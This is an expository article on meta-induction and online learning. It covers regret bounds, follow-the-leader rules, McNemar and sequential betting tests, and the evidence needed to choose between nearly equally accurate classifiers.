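# Choosing among predictive classifiers with similar track records: meta-induction and switching rules

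## Predictors, track records and regret

A predictor is anything that issues a forecast or a label round after round, such as a weather model, a stock analyst, or a program that sorts messages into harmful and harmless. A predictor whose output is a category, like the message-sorting program, is called a classifier. People often have several predictors and must repeatedly decide which one to believe. Meta-induction is the practice of using the predictors' observed past success to choose one of them or combine their outputs. The philosopher Gerhard Schurz, at Heinrich Heine University Düsseldorf, built a theory of it as an answer to an old puzzle about learning from experience. Machine-learning researchers had by then worked out much of the mathematics under the name "prediction with expert advice".

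The problem is easiest to see when the predictors are nearly equal. Suppose a company runs a messaging service and has three classifiers, A, B and C, that label each message harmful or harmless. It has tested all three on the same 1,000 messages. A was right on 951, B on 950 and C on 949, so their success rates are 95.1, 95.0 and 94.9 per cent. Tomorrow the company has to act on the labels of one of them. If it has been using B until now, it must decide whether A's lead of one message is enough reason to switch, and whether to switch back if B leads by one message next week.

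### The prediction game

Both literatures treat this as a game played in rounds. Schurz (2020), in *Metainduction*, a set of summer-school lectures, defines it roughly as follows.

1. There is an endless sequence of events, e₁, e₂ and so on, each of them a number between 0 and 1. For the messaging company an event is the truth about one message: 1 if it is harmful, 0 if it is not.
2. There is a pool of m predictors. Before event n happens, each predictor P in the pool delivers its prediction, predₙ(P). The chooser sees these predictions and then issues one of its own.
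3. The event comes to light, and every prediction incurs a loss between 0 (perfect) and 1 (as wrong as possible). The score for the round is 1 minus the loss.
4. The scores add up. Sucₙ(P) is P's total score after n rounds, and sucₙ(P) = Sucₙ(P)/n is its success rate. For yes/no predictions the success rate is simply the share that were right.

The chooser knows what every member of the pool predicts before committing itself, and afterwards it learns how every member did, including those it ignored. A company that runs only classifier B is not in this position, because it never finds out how A and C would have classified today's messages.

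A chooser does not need to understand its predictors, though. Schurz (2024), in *Meta-inductive Justification of Inductive Generalizations*, counts a method as accessible if the chooser can see its predictions, even when its workings are opaque. The pool can therefore include a vendor's closed model, but not a rival firm's private classifier whose predictions the chooser cannot see. It may also include competing rules for choosing among predictors.

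Regret measures how the chooser has fared. After n rounds it is the total score of the best single predictor in the pool minus the chooser's own total:

regret = max Sucₙ(P) − Sucₙ(chooser)

If the company had followed C throughout, its regret after 1,000 messages would be 951 − 949 = 2, or 0.002 per round. Machine-learning researchers usually count losses instead of scores, but regret is the same either way because a player's loss and score add up to 1 in every round. Schurz uses the term "attractivity" for the amount by which a predictor has outperformed the meta-inductive rule, so the rule's regret is the largest attractivity in the pool.

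Regret compares the chooser with the best *single* predictor in hindsight, not with a chooser that picked a correct classifier for each message. If A, B and C never all erred on the same message, a chooser with perfect foresight could have scored 1,000, and its regret would be minus 49. Regret can therefore be negative, and a rule with zero regret may not have done as well as it could. The textbook *Online Learning* (2019) nevertheless defines its field as the design of algorithms that keep regret small over a sequence of losses, against any competitor, without needing to know in advance which competitor that will be.

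The prediction game is a rather narrow picture of inquiry in general. Sterkenburg grants in *The Meta-Inductive Justification of Induction* that scientists look for general laws as well as forecasts, and that data often arrive all at once rather than one item at a time. A stream of messages fits the game better, provided someone eventually finds out which messages were harmful.

### Yes/no outputs and graded outputs

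Some classifiers output only a label, 0 or 1, while others output a number in between, such as 0.8, that one can read as the probability that the message is harmful. Which theorems apply depends on the kind of output.

For bare labels, the obvious loss is the zero-one loss, which is 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one. For graded outputs, two common choices are the absolute loss |pred − e| and the square loss (pred − e)². If a message is harmful (e = 1) and a classifier gave it 0.8, the absolute loss is 0.2 and the square loss is 0.04. On bare labels, all three losses agree.

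The absolute and square losses reward different behaviour. Suppose a classifier's evidence supports a probability of 0.7. Under the absolute loss, its expected loss is 0.42 if it reports 0.7 but only 0.30 if it reports 1. Under the square loss, its expected loss is 0.21 if it reports 0.7 and 0.30 if it reports 1. Statisticians call a loss proper if, like the square loss, it is minimised in expectation by reporting the probability the evidence supports. Anyone who compares classifiers by success rate should know which loss was used, because changing the loss can reverse the ranking of two graded classifiers.

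The absolute and square losses are both convex, which means that the loss of a weighted average of predictions is never greater than the weighted average of their losses, and may be smaller. Suppose a message is harmful, and one classifier gives 0.9 and another 0.5. Their square losses are 0.01 and 0.25, which average 0.13. The average prediction is 0.7, and its square loss is only 0.09.

If a chooser must round its weighted average prediction to a label, its loss can exceed the weighted average of the classifiers' losses. Suppose one classifier has weight 0.4 and outputs 1 (harmful), another has weight 0.6 and outputs 0, and the message is harmful. The weighted average of their losses is 0.6. The weighted average of their outputs is 0.4, which the chooser must round down to 0, for a loss of 1.

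Schurz proves that no single rule can be optimal in every yes/no game. The proof uses two predictors, one that always outputs 1 and one that always outputs 0. Whatever rule is used to issue labels, each event turns out to be the opposite of the label just issued, so the rule's success rate is 0. But one of the two predictors is right in every round, so at least one of them has a success rate of 0.5 or more. Lugosi, in *online learning with structured experts*, makes the same calculation for a chooser who must pick one of two predictors each round, where the one picked always has loss 1 and the other has loss 0. After n rounds the chooser has lost n. The two predictors' losses also sum to n, so the better one has lost at most n/2, and the chooser's regret per round is at least one half.

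A chooser that can predict values between 0 and 1 is much harder to force into high regret. It can predict 0.5, which loses half a point under the absolute loss whatever the outcome, and move its prediction towards one of the constant predictors as soon as that predictor has the better record.

Events that always go against the chooser are an extreme case, which the proofs need only because they concern guarantees without exceptions. Weather does not behave like that, but people who write harmful messages can to a degree, since they may work out which classifier is in use and reword their messages until they get past it. A chooser that can only output labels can also draw its label at random, with probabilities that follow the weights. Sterkenburg notes that the results for graded outputs then carry over in expectation, though Schurz objects that this holds only if the events do not depend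 on the draw.

### Optimality and success

A rule for choosing among predictors is access-optimal if, for every possible sequence of events, it is at least as successful in the long run as every predictor in its pool. This means the gap max sucₙ(P) − sucₙ(chooser) must shrink to zero or below as n grows. The events need not follow a stable pattern or be random, and someone may be manipulating them.

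This guarantee limits only the gap. If senders of harmful messages find a new style of wording next month, and A, B and C all drop to 50 per cent, an access-optimal rule that draws on these three will drift down to about 50 per cent with them, and the guarantee will still hold. A guarantee of success, which philosophers in this debate call reliability, would set a minimum success rate above what guessing achieves. Schurz holds that no one can prove such a minimum in advance, because there are conceivable worlds in which every method fails. A method can still be optimal in those worlds, but only as the "best of a bad lot".

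Long-run optimality also allows a rule to do arbitrarily badly for the first million rounds, so the more useful theorems limit the gap after any finite number of rounds n as well. Schurz reports that, given a convex loss, the gap for one rule that weights m predictors by their success never exceeds 1.77 × √(ln m / n). With three predictors and 1,000 rounds, this limit is 0.059, or 5.9 percentage points, while the three classifiers in the example differ by 0.2 points. Lowering the limit to 0.1 points, the size of A's lead over B, would take about 3.4 million rounds. The limit applies to the worst possible sequence, and the rule will usually do far better on ordinary data. Still, someone choosing among nearly equal predictors should not expect the guarantee to settle differences this small.

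### From Hume's problem to expert advice

The philosophical side of the subject begins with David Hume, who asked in 1739 what justifies induction, the step from observed cases to unobserved ones, such as from bread that has nourished so far to the next loaf. Henderson, in *The Problem of Induction*, sets out Hume's argument as a dilemma. Pure reasoning cannot support the step, because we can suppose without contradiction that nature might change its course. Reasoning from experience cannot support it either, because all such reasoning already assumes that the future will resemble the past. This circularity is a problem because the same kind of reasoning could defend the opposite policy. Schurz repeats Wesley Salmon's point that a person who always bets against past patterns can argue that this policy has failed until now and therefore, by that very policy, is about to succeed.

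In the 1930s Hans Reichenbach gave up on showing that induction is reliable and argued instead that it is the best bet available. He compared it to the choice facing a physician who does not know whether an operation will save the patient but knows that nothing else will. His rule was to expect events to keep occurring at about the frequency observed so far. The rule will converge on the long-run frequency if there is one, and he thought that no method could succeed if there is none.

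That last step is wrong, as critics saw by 1936. A sequence might have one 1, then two 0s, four 1s, eight 0s and so on, with each block twice as long as the one before. The share of 1s swings for ever between roughly a third and two thirds, yet anyone who has spotted the doubling can predict every term. A clairvoyant, if there were one, would raise the same difficulty. Reichenbach replied that we would discover the clairvoyant's good record by induction. Briesen's *In Defence of Science* says that Reichenbach only hinted at this answer.

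Schurz's article *The Meta-inductivist's Winning Strategy in the Prediction Game* (2008) and his book *Hume's problem solved* (2019) apply induction to methods of predicting events instead of to the events themselves. For any fixed method of predicting events, one can describe a world in which that method always fails and another always succeeds, so no such method is optimal against every competitor. A meta-inductive rule escapes this argument as long as the successful method is in its pool, because the rule can use that method's record and predictions. The claim doesn't cover methods outside the pool, which Schurz accepts because he considers a method nobody can consult useless. He then argues that the track record of ordinary induction justifies relying on it, a conclusion that other philosophers dispute.

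The theorems came largely from computer science. Sterkenburg credits work from the 1990s by Nick Littlestone and Manfred Warmuth and by Vladimir Vovk. A 2006 textbook collected this work, and Schurz drew his main optimality results from it. The textbook calls the predictors experts, and an expert may be a person, a formula or a black box. Its aim was to find algorithms that work without a statistical model of the data, rather than to answer Hume. A messaging company whose users keep changing their habits wants much the same kind of algorithm.

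### Stay, switch or combine

Every morning the company can stay with the incumbent (the classifier it followed yesterday), switch to a challenger, or combine the outputs of several classifiers into a label of its own.

A company that only ever stays with its current predictor or switches to another is using a one-favourite rule, which follows exactly one predictor in each round and receives that predictor's score. The simplest such rule, imitate-the-best, always follows the predictor with the highest success rate so far. More cautious versions switch only when a challenger's lead reaches a certain size. All of these rules are vulnerable to Lugosi's counterexample, in which the predictor they pick is always the wrong one.

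Combining classifiers removes the need to choose a favourite, but using more of them does not guarantee better predictions. Suppose the company takes a simple majority vote of A, B and C, which made 49, 50 and 51 errors. If no two of them ever erred on the same message, the vote is right on all 1,000. If their errors always fall in pairs, the vote can be wrong on as many as 75 messages (24 that A and B both miss, 25 for A and C, 26 for B and C). Its success rate is then 92.5 per cent, lower than that of any classifier in the pool. The three classifiers' success rates are the same in both cases, so the company has to count how often their errors coincide on individual messages to tell the cases apart.

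## How much evidence separates two similar classifiers

A's lead of one message over B could easily be luck. If both classifiers have a 95 per cent chance of being right on any new message, each one's total on a random test of 1,000 messages will typically fall about 7 above or below the expected 950, and B might well score higher on a fresh test. The company can learn more by checking which messages each classifier got wrong than by comparing the totals.

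### Counting only the disagreements

Because A and B labelled the same messages, the company can sort the messages into four groups: both right, both wrong, only A right, and only B right. Let b and c be the sizes of the last two groups. Messages in the first two groups count equally in both records, so A's lead is b − c. All the evidence about which classifier is better comes from the b + c messages that exactly one of them got right. The share of all messages that fall in these two groups is the disagreement rate.

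If A and B are equally good, each of these messages is like the toss of a fair coin, adding 1 to A's lead or subtracting 1 from it. Each toss has variance 1, so after b + c tosses the lead has a standard deviation of √(b + c). Dividing the lead by this number gives

z = (b − c)/√(b + c)

This is McNemar's test, which Quinn McNemar introduced in 1947. When two classifiers are equally accurate, z falls outside the range −1.96 to 1.96 about 5 per cent of the time, and by convention a value outside that range counts as evidence of a difference "at the 5 per cent level".

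Suppose A and B disagree on 31 messages, and A is right on 16 of them. Then z is 0.18, the lowest possible value for 31 disagreements. A would need to be right on 21 to pass 1.96, and even that is borderline, because 1.96 comes from the normal curve, which only approximates the probabilities of coin tosses. The exact probability of 31 tosses splitting at least that unevenly is 7 per cent. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, found a similar case on a public benchmark of 10,042 questions, where one language model led another by 0.46 percentage points. The probability of a gap at least that large by chance was 4.9 per cent by the approximation and 5.4 per cent by the exact calculation.

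The success rates alone do not determine b + c. If A's 49 errors are all among B's 50, the two classifiers disagree on one message, and if they share no errors, they disagree on 99. A given lead is stronger evidence when there are fewer disagreements. A lead of 10 has a z of 3.2 if the split is 10 to 0, but only 1.05 if it is 50 to 40. *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026), an audit of systems that answer questions about videos, treats a gain of 3.0 points as more informative than one of 3.5 points on the same number of questions, because the two versions compared for the smaller gain disagreed much less often.

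### How many cases a comparison needs

The power of a test is the chance that it detects a real difference of a given size, and researchers often aim for 80 per cent. Write g for the true gap in success rates and r for the disagreement rate. The standard formula for the number of shared cases, which Kotawala uses, is then

N = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (r − g²)/g²

The two scores on a single case differ by 1, −1 or 0, and r − g² is the variance of that difference. The 1.96 comes from the 5 per cent significance level. The 0.84 is how far above 1.96 the expected value of z must lie for 80 per cent of samples to exceed 1.96.

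For success rates of 95.0 and 95.5 per cent and a disagreement rate of 3 per cent, the formula gives 7.85 × 0.029975/0.000025, or about 9,400 labelled messages. On average, the two classifiers will disagree on about 283 of these, with the better one right on about 165 and the other on about 118. If the company instead tests each classifier on different messages, one sample may be harder than the other by chance. The variance then rises to 0.95 × 0.05 + 0.955 × 0.045, or about 0.09, and the company needs about 28,400 messages per classifier, nearly 57,000 in all.

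Shared messages needed for 80 per cent power at the 5 per cent level:

| Gap in success rate | 1% disagreement | 3% disagreement | 9% disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 points | 3,100 | 9,400 | 28,200 |
| 0.2 points | 19,600 | 58,900 | 177,000 |
| 0.1 points | 78,500 | 235,000 | 706,000 |

Detecting a gap of 0.1 percentage points, the size of A's lead over B, would take 235,000 messages if the two classifiers disagreed on 3 per cent of them. Halving the gap roughly quadruples the number of messages needed.

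Public rankings of language models often fall short of this standard. Among the ten best models on MMLU-Pro, a test of 12,032 questions, Kotawala found that 4 of the 9 gaps between adjacent models were too small to resolve at 80 per cent power. Adjusting for the tendency of questions on the same subject to be easy or hard together raised the count to 6. Similarly, 200 near-copies of one fraudulent message in a company's test set provide far less evidence than 200 independent cases. When a gap is unresolved, the two classifiers may still differ in accuracy, but the test was too small to show whether they do.

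When two yes/no classifiers give different labels, exactly one is right, so the company can run both and ask people to judge only the messages on which they disagree. In the example, this takes about 283 human judgements instead of 9,400. *Pay Only for Disagreement* (Balachandran, 2026) uses this principle in a procedure for approving model updates. The disagreement rate is also an upper limit on the gap in accuracy, so if two classifiers disagree on 0.1 per cent of messages and the company would tolerate a loss of 0.2 points, it needs no labels. In Balachandran's tests, 56 per cent of harmless updates passed without labels. Where labels were necessary, the procedure used a median of 327, against 2,906 for labelling everything. The guarantee fails if the choice of what to label depends on the outcome, for example if staff review only messages that users complained about.

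### Equal accuracy, different decisions

The disagreement rate is also the share of decisions that depend on which classifier the company picks. *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (Marx, Calmon and Ustun, 2019) uses "predictive multiplicity" for cases where models of nearly equal accuracy give conflicting predictions. Its example has 100 data points and four simple classifiers, each right on 75. Any two of the classifiers disagree on 50 points, and all four agree on none.

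They then measured it on COMPAS, a dataset for predicting whether criminal defendants will reoffend. A model 1 per cent less accurate than the best one made different predictions for over 17 per cent of people. For 44 per cent of people, the prediction of at least one model within that margin differed from the best model's. These are worst cases, because the researchers searched for the models that conflicted most. Two classifiers trained in the ordinary way may agree much more.

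The more accurate two classifiers are, the less they can disagree. Marx and colleagues prove that the share of cases on which two models disagree is at most twice the first model's error rate plus the difference between their error rates. For A and B this is 2 × 4.9 + 0.1, or 9.9 per cent, which matches the 99 messages above. On a service with a million messages a day, a disagreement rate of 3 per cent means that the labels of 30,000 messages a day depend on which classifier is used. *Algorithmic Arbitrariness in Content Moderation* (2024) measures this kind of disagreement among classifiers that flag toxic speech.

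The company's choice affects more senders when the two classifiers disagree often, but a small lead is then weaker evidence, so the company needs more cases to find out which is better.

Counting conflicting labels can miss disagreement between classifiers with graded outputs. *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* (2022) gives an example of two models that make the same yes/no prediction in every case, although one puts the risk in a particular case at 9.3 per cent and the other puts it at 40 per cent. McNemar's test would have no conflicting labels to count. Lowering the cut-off for flagging to 30 per cent would make the two models disagree about that case.

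### Checking after every round

All of these error rates hold only if the company chooses the number of messages in advance and tests once. In practice it may recalculate z every day as newly checked messages arrive, and switch the first time z passes 1.96. Between equally accurate classifiers, the typical lead and the lead needed to pass the test both grow with √(b + c), so collecting more data doesn't remove the danger of a false finding. Each time the number of disagreements doubles, z takes a partly new random value, and sooner or later one of these values will be large enough to pass the test. The textbook *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024) concludes that under typical conditions someone who keeps checking is certain to make a false finding eventually.

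Testing repeatedly as data arrive can seriously inflate the rate of false findings, even in samples of ordinary size. *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) reports simulated surveys where the tested effect was absent. Testing after every 10 respondents, from the 100th to the 2,500th, produced a false finding in about 35 per cent of the simulations instead of the nominal 5 per cent.

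Anytime-valid methods keep the error rate within its limit no matter how often the company checks the results or when it stops. The simplest version is a series of imaginary bets. The company starts with a capital of 1 and, at each disagreement, stakes a fixed fraction λ of its current capital on the challenger. If the challenger is right, the capital is multiplied by 1 + λ, and if the incumbent is right, by 1 − λ. If the challenger is no better than the incumbent, the capital does not grow on average, and a 1939 theorem of Jean Ville's implies that its chance of *ever* reaching 20 is at most 1 in 20. The company can therefore check after every message and switch when the capital, known as an e-value, reaches 20.

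ZayxShawn (2026), in *PACE*, tried the betting test on software agents that repeatedly propose changes to their own instructions. The usual practice is to keep a change if it raises the score on a small set of problems. In runs with one helpful change among many useless ones, 30 to 42 per cent of the changes kept under that practice brought no improvement on separate problems. The betting test kept only the helpful change. An ordinary paired test with a fixed number of problems did equally well, so the result supports paired testing more than betting. The 5 per cent limit also applies to each challenger separately, so a company that tries 100 useless challengers could make up to five false switches on average. Balachandran deals with this by giving each successive comparison a smaller share of a fixed error budget.

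The size of the stake matters a lot when the classifiers are close. ZayxShawn staked half the capital each time, and at that stake the capital grows in the long run only if the challenger wins more than about 63 per cent of the disagreements. In the example of 95.0 against 95.5 per cent, it wins about 58 per cent. After a record of 165 to 118, a company staking half would have less than a millionth of its starting capital, while one staking a sixth would have about 50 times its starting capital and good reason to switch. Ville's limit on false findings holds for either stake, but a test is likely to detect the difference only with the smaller one.

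Choe and Ramdas (2021), in *Comparing Sequential Forecasters*, average over many stakes instead of picking one. They also construct confidence sequences, which are ranges that, with 95 per cent probability, contain the true average difference in score at every moment. They compared the baseball forecasts of the website FiveThirtyEight with probabilities derived from betting odds over 25,165 games. After the last game, the range put the odds ahead by 0.0006 to 0.0027 points per game under the square loss. The gap is tiny, but the range excludes zero, and the method does not assume that the forecasters or the games stayed the same over the ten years.

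Kotawala estimates that being able to look at the results at any time roughly doubles the threshold a comparison has to pass, and on MMLU-Pro it left one more pair of neighbours unresolved.

### The best of several records

The company will probably take A's 95.1 per cent as an estimate of A's future success rate. This estimate is likely to be too high, because A happened to score highest of the three. Suppose all three classifiers have a true success rate of 95 per cent. On 1,000 messages, each classifier's measured rate has a standard deviation of 0.69 points, and if their errors are independent, the highest of the three rates will on average be 0.58 points above the truth. With ten such classifiers, the average excess is about 1.06 points. Overlapping errors reduce the excess, but if each pair disagrees on 3 per cent of messages, it is still about 0.33 points for three classifiers, or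 three times A's lead over B.

In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) measured this effect on 14 language-model benchmarks. They repeatedly drew a smaller random sample of a benchmark's tasks, found the model with the highest score on that sample, and measured how far that score exceeded the model's score on the full set. After scaling the excess down to match the full number of tasks, they estimate that the top scores were 0.09 to 3.86 points too high. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks, the correction lowered the two leaders' scores from 79.2 to 78.3 per cent, and 13 of 173 models formed a leading group whose order the data could not determine. The top score on that benchmark rose 13 times in 2025, and 7 of those increases were smaller than the estimated 0.9-point bias.

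The bias shrinks with the square root of the number of cases, so halving it takes four times as many cases. A simpler remedy is to pick the winner on one set of messages and estimate its success rate on another. A company that skips this step should expect the classifier it picks to do somewhat worse after the switch than before, even if neither the classifier nor the messages have changed.

Economists have a related test for searches among many forecasting models. *Forecasting* (2020), a review of the field, describes the "reality check" that Halbert White introduced in 2000 to address the danger that, when enough models are tried, one will come out ahead by chance.

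### Which classifier will do better next

McNemar's test assumes that each message is drawn independently from the same source. Forecasts made over time often violate this assumption, since a classifier that misses a new type of fraud on Monday will probably miss it on Tuesday too. In 1995 Francis Diebold and Roberto Mariano proposed a test that allows for this dependence. Its statistic is the average difference between two forecasters' losses per round, divided by a standard error that accounts for correlation between neighbouring rounds. With yes/no predictions and independent rounds, the result is nearly the same as McNemar's z.

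An average over the whole record can hide differences within parts of it. If A was two points better in spring and B two points better in autumn, the average difference is zero. *Comparing predictive ability in presence of instability over a very short time* (2024) explains that the Diebold–Mariano test loses power when a difference exists in only part of the record, and loses more the shorter that part is. Raffaella Giacomini and Barbara Rossi's 2010 fluctuation test tests for such local differences, but it has less power than the Diebold–Mariano test when the difference is constant.

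In 2006, Giacomini and Halbert White asked which of two forecasters should do better next, given what is known now. Their null hypothesis is that the expected difference in loss is zero whatever the available information. *Forecasting day-ahead electricity prices* (2020) presents the test as a regression of today's loss difference on facts known yesterday, such as earlier loss differences. If the regression includes only a constant, it reduces to the Diebold–Mariano test.

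Suppose that on days after a wave of spam, classifier A is right on 97 per cent of messages and classifier B on 93 per cent, that the rates are reversed on other days, and that both kinds of day are equally common. Both classifiers are then right 95 per cent of the time overall, so a test that compares their averages cannot separate them, however much data it uses. A regression that includes the previous day's spam can find the pattern, and a company that used this pattern to choose its classifier each morning would be right 97 per cent of the time.

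Zhu and Timmermann (2020), in *Can Two Forecasts Have the Same Conditional Expected Accuracy?*, show that the null hypothesis of the Giacomini–White test cannot be true when forecasters re-estimate their models on a moving window of recent data, which is the situation the test was designed for. For many common kinds of data it is false even without re-estimation, so we may learn little from rejecting it. Choe and Ramdas also show that, under continuous checking, the test exceeds its 5 per cent error rate after roughly 1,000 rounds, and Diebold and Mariano's test does so after roughly 100. A company that thinks it has found a pattern like the one with spam waves can check it more directly by fixing the rule now and comparing its score on later messages with the scores from always using A and always using B.

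## Following the current leader

The company can act before it knows which classifier is really better. It can use imitate-the-best, which machine-learning researchers call follow-the-leader or the greedy algorithm. In each round, the rule works as follows.

1. The rule compares the total scores of all predictors in the pool up to the previous round.
2. It copies the prediction of the one with the highest total.
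3. If several predictors share the highest total, it copies the one that comes first in a list drawn up before the game.

In round 1 every total is zero, so the rule copies the first predictor on the list.

Ties are common with yes/no predictions, and step 3 has two versions for when the incumbent is among the tied leaders. In *Learning, Regret minimization, and Equilibria*, Blum and Mansour always choose the tied leader with the lowest number, so a challenger with a lower number than the incumbent replaces it as soon as they tie. In *Meta-Induction and the Wisdom of Crowds*, Thorn and Schurz (2012) write that the rule changes its favourite when another predictor becomes strictly better, which suggests that the incumbent stays in place when tied. The guarantees below hold for both versions, but different sequences defeat each version.

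### When one predictor leads for good

The central theorem about this rule comes from *The Meta-inductivist's Winning Strategy in the Prediction Game*. Suppose that after round n_B, and after every later round, one predictor has a strictly higher success rate than all the others. Then for every n,

sucₙ(imitate-the-best) ≥ max sucₙ − n_B/n

The claim holds trivially up to round n_B, because n_B/n is at least 1 and two success rates can't differ by more than 1. From round n_B + 1 onwards, the rule copies the best predictor and gets the same score in every round, so the gap between their total scores stops changing. That gap is at most n_B, because two scores can differ by at most one point per round. Dividing by n shows that their success rates differ by at most n_B/n.

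If the lasting leader emerges at round 400, the rule's total is never more than 400 points behind the best classifier's. Its success rate is therefore at most 400/10,000 = 0.04 below the best after 10,000 rounds, and at most 0.004 below after 100,000. If the best classifier is right on 95 per cent of the first 10,000 messages, the company would be right on at least 91 per cent of them.

Because the rule copies predictions instead of averaging them, the theorem does not need a convex loss. It therefore covers bare labels, whose average may not be a valid label.

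The theorem is less useful for planning, because the company cannot tell when it has reached round n_B. A lead that has lasted for 5,000 messages may still disappear. In *Wise Crowds, Clever Meta-Inductivists*, Thorn calls the assumption that a lasting leader exists "rather strong", and it is especially strong for classifiers with track records as similar as those of A, B and C.

### What a change of lead costs

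The bound treats all of the first 400 rounds as lost, which is far too pessimistic in most cases. For yes/no predictions, we can calculate the rule's regret exactly.

The rule's regret after n rounds equals the number of times a challenger has overtaken the incumbent. Before each round, the incumbent has the highest total, possibly tied with others. If the incumbent is right, the rule's total and the highest total both rise by 1, so regret stays the same. If the incumbent and every predictor tied with it are wrong, neither total rises, and regret is again unchanged. Regret grows only when the incumbent is wrong and a predictor tied with it is right. That predictor then overtakes the incumbent, and regret rises by 1.

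Schurz calls this the delay problem. A change of lead becomes visible only in the results of the round in which it happens, and by then the rule has already copied the wrong predictor.

Suppose the company follows A, which has 951 points to B's 950. If B wins the next disagreement, the two are tied and regret has not changed. If B also wins the one after that, regret rises by 1 and the company switches to B.

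The theorem works because a lasting leader puts an end to overtaking. Even without a lasting leader, the rule is as good as the best predictor in the long run, provided that overtakings become rare relative to the number of rounds. Two equally accurate classifiers whose errors are independent from one message to the next will keep swapping the lead forever, but the swaps become so infrequent that the loss per round still shrinks to zero. Schurz says in his lectures that imitate-the-best is access-optimal only where success rates settle into a stable order, which is a stricter condition than necessary for yes/no predictions.

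### A guarantee without a lasting leader

Blum and Mansour prove a bound that holds for every sequence, whether or not anyone leads for good. If the best of m predictors makes L* mistakes, imitate-the-best makes at most

m·L* + m − 1

To see why, consider the group of predictors tied for the fewest mistakes. The incumbent always belongs to this group. Each time the rule errs, the incumbent has made one more mistake and drops out. After at most m such errors, the whole group has dropped out and the lowest count has risen by 1. So the rule makes at most m mistakes for each mistake of the best predictor. After the last rise it can make at most m − 1 more, because an mth would cause another rise.

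If the best of three classifiers makes 49 errors on 1,000 messages, the rule makes at most 3 × 49 + 2 = 149, for a success rate of at least 85.1 per cent. With ten classifiers the limit is 499 errors, and the guaranteed success rate falls to 50.1 per cent. A larger pool may contain a better classifier, but it also contains more classifiers that can make errors while the rule is following them.

The bound is much better when some predictor is perfect. Feldbacher-Escamilla (2019), in *Epistemic Engineering*, shows that with m predictors, following the first one on the list that has not yet erred leads to at most m − 1 mistakes, however long the game lasts. Each mistake eliminates one predictor, and the perfect one always remains. With 100 predictors, the rule makes at most 99 mistakes.

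The mistake bound also sharpens Schurz's theorem. Suppose three yes/no classifiers compete and the lasting leader emerges at round 400. Even if the rule erred in all 400 rounds, the best classifier must have erred at least 133 times, so the rule is at most 267 points behind by then. After 10,000 rounds, its shortfall is therefore at most 0.027 per round instead of 0.04.

Breaking ties at random helps too. Blum and Mansour show that a rule that picks randomly among the tied leaders makes at most (1 + ln m)·L* + ln m mistakes on average, provided the outcomes do not depend on the draw. For three classifiers, the best of which makes 49 errors, the bound is about 104 instead of 149.

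### Independent data with a clear best predictor

Worst-case performance is a poor guide to performance on ordinary data. *Adaptive algorithms for meta-induction*, a review of rules from machine learning, reports that when each round's losses are independent draws from a fixed distribution, follow-the-leader has constant regret, meaning that its total regret stays below a bound that does not depend on the number of rounds. Many algorithms with better worst-case guarantees do worse on such data.

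The ceiling depends on how far apart the predictors' success rates are. In the earlier example, the classifiers have success rates of 95.5 and 95.0 per cent and disagree on 3 per cent of cases. The better one wins most of the disagreements, so its lead tends to grow and returns to zero only a limited number of times. Let g again be the gap in success rates and r the disagreement rate. By a standard calculation for random walks, the expected number of overtakings over an endless future is r/(2g) − ½ if the better classifier comes first on the list, and r/(2g) + ½ if it comes second. In the example, these values are 2.5 and 3.5.

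For a gap of 0.1 points, the expected regret is about 15 errors in total, although reliably detecting that gap took 235,000 labelled messages. Following the leader adds few errors here because the two classifiers are nearly equal and the company soon uses the better one most of the time. The ceiling on expected regret rises as g shrinks, and there is no ceiling when the classifiers are exactly equal.

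Psychologists have found similar strengths in a related rule called take-the-best. It guesses which of two German cities is larger by using the most reliable cue that distinguishes them, such as whether only one is a state capital. In *Cognitive success*, Schurz (2014) explains that simple rules like this often beat weighted combinations of cues when there are few cases to learn from, because weights fitted to a small sample also fit its random variation. Some psychologists recommend take-the-best where the cues overlap a lot and differ widely in reliability. Nearly equal classifiers differ too little in reliability to fit this recommendation well, although Schurz reports counterexamples to it both where the conditions hold and where they don't.

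### Leaders that alternate

Constant regret depends on independence, because if two predictors are right alternately, imitate-the-best can choose the wrong one every time. The table shows the first six messages on which A and B disagree. Ties go to A, which is first on the list.

| Disagreement | Points before it (A, B) | Rule follows | Right classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0, 0 | A | B |
| 2 | 0, 1 | B | A |
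| 3 | 1, 1 | A | B |
| 4 | 1, 2 | B | A |
| 5 | 2, 2 | A | B |
| 6 | 2, 3 | B | A |

Suppose A always outputs 1, B always outputs 0, and the events are 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on. The rule outputs 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0 and is wrong in every round, while A and B are each right half the time. *The No Free Lunch Theorem* (2019) uses the same sequence against a method that predicts whichever event has been more frequent so far and predicts 1 in a tie. Imitate-the-best is equivalent to this method when it chooses between A and B.

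The version that keeps its current classifier in a tie does better on this sequence. It stays with B from round 2 onwards and is right in every second round after that. But it is wrong in every round of the sequence 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, in which each event after the first comes twice in a row.

The loss is limited when both classifiers are highly accurate. Each overtaking after the first requires two disagreements, one to bring the challenger level and another to put it ahead, so the regret cannot exceed half the number of disagreements, rounded up. If A and B are both right on 930 of 1,000 messages, both wrong on 30, and alternately right on the other 40, each has a success rate of 95 per cent and the rule has 93 per cent. In general, a disagreement rate of 3 per cent limits the loss to about 1.5 percentage points, whatever the order of the messages.

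Such patterns can arise without anyone intending them. Suppose A is right on 97 per cent of messages by day and 93 per cent by night, B is the reverse, and the company compares their totals after each twelve-hour shift. If the totals are so close that one good shift changes the leader, the company will use A every night, because A has just had the better day, and B every day, because B has just had the better night. It will be right on 93 per cent of messages, although either classifier alone would have been right on 95 per cent.

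### Systematic deceivers

An alternating sequence defeats one particular rule, and a company could change the rule to suit the sequence. But an extension of the same idea defeats every deterministic rule that follows one predictor at a time. A rule is deterministic if the record so far determines which predictor it follows next, without any random choice.

For any such rule and any k predictors, with k at least 2, we can construct a sequence of rounds in which the predictor the rule is about to follow is always wrong and all the others are right. The rule then scores zero in every round. The predictors make one mistake per round in total, so after n rounds at least one of them has made at most n/k mistakes. The best predictor therefore has a success rate of at least 1 − 1/k. This proof by Blum and Mansour extends Lugosi's two-predictor calculation described earlier.

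With ten predictors, the gap is at least 0.9. The rule does worse relative to the best predictor as the pool grows, because each predictor has to be wrong less often.

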